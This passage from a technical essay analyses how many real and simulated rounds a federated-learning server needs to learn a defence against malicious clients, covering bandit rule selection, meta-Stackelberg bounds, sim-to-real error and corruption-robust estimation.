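A better algorithm can't avoid the squared gap. *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification* (2021) cites a lower bound on the number of samples needed to find the best of several options with error probability δ. The bound is proportional to ln(1/δ) times the sum of 1/Δᵢ², where Δᵢ is how far option i falls behind the best. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (Yao, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) determines almost exactly how many samples the problem requires when rewards are normally distributed, and the same sum is central to its answer. A rule 0.5 points behind the best adds 100 times as much to this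 sum as a rule 5 points behind.

The server uses most of its rounds to compare rules that perform almost equally well, although choosing the wrong one of these does little harm. A server with few rounds should aim to eliminate the bad rules rather than rank the good ones.

### Getting more from each round

Context can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed to learn a defence. Suppose an attack is under way in half of all rounds. The median is 3 points better than averaging during an attack and 2 points worse otherwise, so it is 0.5 points better on average. A server that can't tell the two conditions apart needs at least 250 rounds per rule to detect this difference. A server that can tell them apart needs 7 rounds per rule during attacks and 16 at other times, or 46 in total for the two rules. It also learns a better policy, because it switches rules instead of always using the median.

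But irrelevant context slows learning. If the median is 0.5 points better in both conditions and the server learns about each separately, it needs about 1,000 rounds instead of 500. LinUCB, the method in FedStrategist, limits the extra rounds by fitting one weight per measurement, but this can cause errors if the true relationship isn't linear.

A server needs even fewer rounds if it applies every rule to the same updates. The random choice of clients then affects all the rules similarly, so its effect largely cancels out when the server compares them. If the scores of two rules have a correlation of 0.9, about 25 rounds are enough to detect the 0.5-point gap.

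More trusted data also reduces the number of rounds needed. At 70% accuracy, a score from 200 test images has a standard error of 3.2 points. Reducing the error to 2 points takes about 525 images, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,100. If this were the only source of noise, going from 525 images to 2,100 would cut the rounds needed per rule from 251 to 63.

### Why 50 rounds taught FedStrategist little

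The difference between aggregation rules in a single round can be small. In the FedStrategist stealth test by Haque and colleagues, plain averaging finished 6.2 points ahead of the median, an average of 0.12 points per round over 50 rounds. In the last ten rounds, accuracy under the two rules had standard deviations of 1.25 and 0.81 points. The reward is a change in accuracy, so it contains the noise of two measurements. If the rewards were independent, the server would need about 2,300 rounds per rule to detect the difference.

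The agent had results from only two rounds of the median, so it can hardly have based its preference for averaging on the accuracy of the two rules.

Even a very large difference would have been hard to learn this way. The median finished 17.4 points ahead of Krum on very unequal data, but by the same calculation, learning this would have taken about 130 rounds with each rule.

Longer trials would help a lot. If the server kept one rule for all 50 rounds, the total change in accuracy would depend only on the first and last readings, so the noise would stay the same while the difference between the two rules grew to 6.2 points. One such trial per rule would be enough. However, both trials have to start from the same model, because accuracy rises more slowly as training goes on. This is possible in a simulator, where training can be restarted for each rule, but not on a live server.

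### What the meta-Stackelberg bounds count

The meta-Stackelberg defence does most of its learning in simulation. Li and colleagues bound how much simulation it needs to come within ε of a first-order equilibrium, where neither side's gradient leaves much room for improvement. The bound combines three counts:

- The server needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations. Each iteration that starts with more than ε of room for improvement raises the server's reward by an amount proportional to ε², and the total possible rise is limited.
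- Each iteration needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. The proof requires the error in the estimated gradient to be of order ε², and averaging n samples shrinks this error only in proportion to 1/√n.
- The simulated attacker needs on the order of ln(1/ε) training steps per iteration, because each step removes a fixed fraction of its distance from a best response.

Multiplying these gives 1/ε⁶ samples, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many samples.

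Each sample is a complete simulated training run. With every constant set to 1, ε = 0.1 would take a million runs, or 500 million simulated rounds if each run lasts 500 rounds. The experiments used about 1,000 runs. The constants are unknown, so nobody can say what value of ε that number of runs corresponds to. The constants could be very large, because they grow with the sixth power of a quantity that includes the width of the policy space.

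The printed formula for the number of samples mistakenly puts the variance of the gradient estimates in the denominator, which would mean that noisier estimates need fewer samples. The proof correctly puts the variance in the numerator. The dependence on ε is the same in both versions.

ε measures how much a small change in the policy's parameters could still raise the reward, as estimated from the slope. An ε of 0.01 therefore does not mean that accuracy is within one percentage point of the best possible. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply ε by ten without changing the defence. A policy that clips every update to almost nothing could also have a very small ε, if small changes to its parameters still left the updates clipped, even though the global model would hardly learn.

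The theorem also does not bound regret during real training, when the server is still adapting. It shows only that some iteration reaches the required ε, and that iteration may not be the last.

The bound is an upper limit, so fewer samples may be enough. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refines the analysis for a related class of two-level problems. Guarantees of a global optimum are rarer. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025), which studies a leader facing a very large population, also proves convergence only to a point where the leader's gradient is zero. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), earlier theory on learning in Stackelberg games either gave local convergence or relied on strong assumptions, such as a myopic follower.

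### Simulated rounds in place of real ones

In practice, the meta-Stackelberg defence needs only 100 or 200 trusted images and 50 or 100 real rounds of adaptation, a tenth of the training run.

Pre-training takes about 200,000 simulated rounds for MNIST and 500,000 for CIFAR-10, 400 to 500 times as many as the real run. At ten minutes per round, 500,000 real rounds would take nine and a half years. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with one graphics card, but they don't report how long pre-training took.

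Adaptation also takes more computing than you would expect from the number of real rounds. An appendix lists ten adaptation iterations, with runs of 100 rounds for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. If every iteration uses a new run, the total is twice the length of real training, so the server must simulate most of these rounds, presumably while it waits for clients. The server also reconstructs 32 client images in each real round, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps.

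Simulation introduces systematic error. More simulated rounds give the server a more precise estimate of which rule is better in the simulator, but any difference between the simulator and the real federation remains. In the two-rule example, suppose the simulator's estimate of the difference between the rules is typically off by 1 point. Eight real rounds per rule would give an equally accurate estimate, since 2 × √(2/8) = 1. If the simulator is typically off by only 0.25 points, matching its accuracy takes 128 real rounds per rule.

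Operators in other fields have the same problem. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) reports that policies trained in simulation can perform much worse in real use. In network security, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) describes realistic simulation of machines and networks as feasible, but adds that realistic behaviour by the simulated users and attackers also matters a lot. In federated learning, the operator can likewise copy the server's aggregation code exactly, but has to guess what data honest clients hold and what attackers will do.

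Some of the differences are avoidable. The simulated federation had ten clients, while the real one had 100, of which the server selected ten per round. If 20% of clients are malicious and all ten simulated clients take part in every round, each simulated round has exactly two malicious clients. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values therefore always trims enough for the number of malicious clients. In the real federation, about 32% of rounds would have three or more. Simulating 100 clients and sampling ten would fix this with little extra computation, because only the selected clients have to train.

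The server can correct some of the remaining error by adapting during real rounds. But neither pre-training nor adaptation worked well alone in the experiments, so real and simulated rounds can only partly replace each other.

### How corruption and coverage affect sample complexity

Malicious clients can also corrupt the observations themselves. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) bounds how many extra samples this requires when several agents learn a shared task through a server. The task is a Markov decision process, and the agents estimate the long-term value of each action in each state. The server uses a fixed robust rule rather than learning a defence, but the bound shows how corruption, data coverage and the number of agents interact.

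Their method divides training into at least a few dozen epochs. Within an epoch, each honest agent averages many observations based on the same table of values and then sends one report. The server combines the reports with a trimmed mean and updates the table once. Like momentum, the agents' averaging brings the honest reports closer together, so an attacker can shift the combined result less.

If N agents collect T samples each and a share α of the agents is corrupted, the largest error in the table is at most proportional to

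1/√(λNT) + α/√(λT)

Here λ is the share of an agent's samples that fall on the rarest combination of state and action. The formula leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on the horizon. With 100 agents, 10% of them corrupted, the noise term on the left equals the corruption term on the right. The table shows how each term changes from there.

| Change | Noise term | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|
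| 100 times as many agents | × 0.1 | × 1 |
| Four times as many samples per agent | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Rarest combination a quarter as frequent | × 2 | × 2 |
| 1% corrupted instead of 10% | × 1 | × 0.1 |

Recruiting more agents does not reduce the corruption term if the corrupted share stays the same. Once α is well above 1/√N, only more data per agent, better coverage or fewer corrupted agents will help much. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error of order α/√T.

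Looking further ahead requires many more samples under this bound. The omitted factor is 1/(1 − γ)^2.5, so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 316. Offsetting that increase would take 100,000 times as many samples.

The theorem also applies only when each agent has a great many samples. With 100 agents, γ = 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and 100 equally frequent state-action pairs, it requires more than 70 million per agent. The method needed far fewer in the experiments. In a small task with six states and two actions, 1,600 agents reached an error of about 0.02 with 8,400 samples each.

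That experiment also tested how to handle correlated successive samples. Under the theory, each agent keeps only every 140th sample, so that the ones it keeps are nearly independent. With 8,400 samples available, this left 60 and raised the error to almost 5. Keeping all the correlated samples gave a much lower error. That result does not apply to the rounds just after a server switches aggregation rules, when the scores are biased as well as correlated.

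Coverage matters even more when some agents never see certain states. In an extension of the theorem, N is the number of agents that can observe the least-covered combination, and attackers must be a minority of those agents. Suppose only five hospitals in a federation of 100 treat a rare disease. If three of those five are malicious, they could control what the others learn about it.

The corruption term shrinks with more data because all honest agents face the same task. When clients differ permanently, some differences can't be learned at all. In the federated bandit of Demirel and colleagues, the number of samples each client needs to eliminate an arm is proportional to

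σ² / (Δ − ω)²

where σ is the noise in one reward, Δ is how far the arm falls behind the best and ω is the unavoidable margin from the section on regret. Take the example given there, with a margin of about 0.16, and suppose σ is 0.5. The formula requires about 1,700 samples per client for an arm that exceeds the margin by 0.1 and 6,700 for one that exceeds it by 0.05.

### Costs and guarantees compared

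The table compares typical versions of the four approaches. "Planning" means learning a policy for a known attack that doesn't respond to the defence. The figures for games come from the meta-Stackelberg experiments.

| | Fixed rule | Bandit | Planning | Game with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rounds spent learning | None | A few per option for large differences, hundreds for small ones | None if the simulator is accurate | 50 to 100 |
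| Simulated rounds | None | None | Many full training runs | 200,000 to 500,000 |
| Trusted data | None for the median or Krum; a small set for FLTrust | A validation set, unless the server scores updates directly | Enough to build a simulator and estimate rewards | 100 to 200 images |
| Extra computing | From almost none to many times that of averaging | Little beyond the rules themselves | Training a policy in simulation | Training the defence and the attackers, then adapting during real rounds |
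| Information about attacks | Often a limit on the number of malicious clients | None in advance, but the reward must reflect the harm | The attack method, or a good model of it | A list of attack types, their probabilities and the attackers' goals |
| Guarantee | A minority of bad updates has limited influence in each round, if honest updates are similar | Low regret against the best fixed option, if choices don't affect later rewards | A near-optimal policy if learning succeeds, with a loss that grows with the simulator's error | An approximate first-order equilibrium in the simulator, under strong assumptions |
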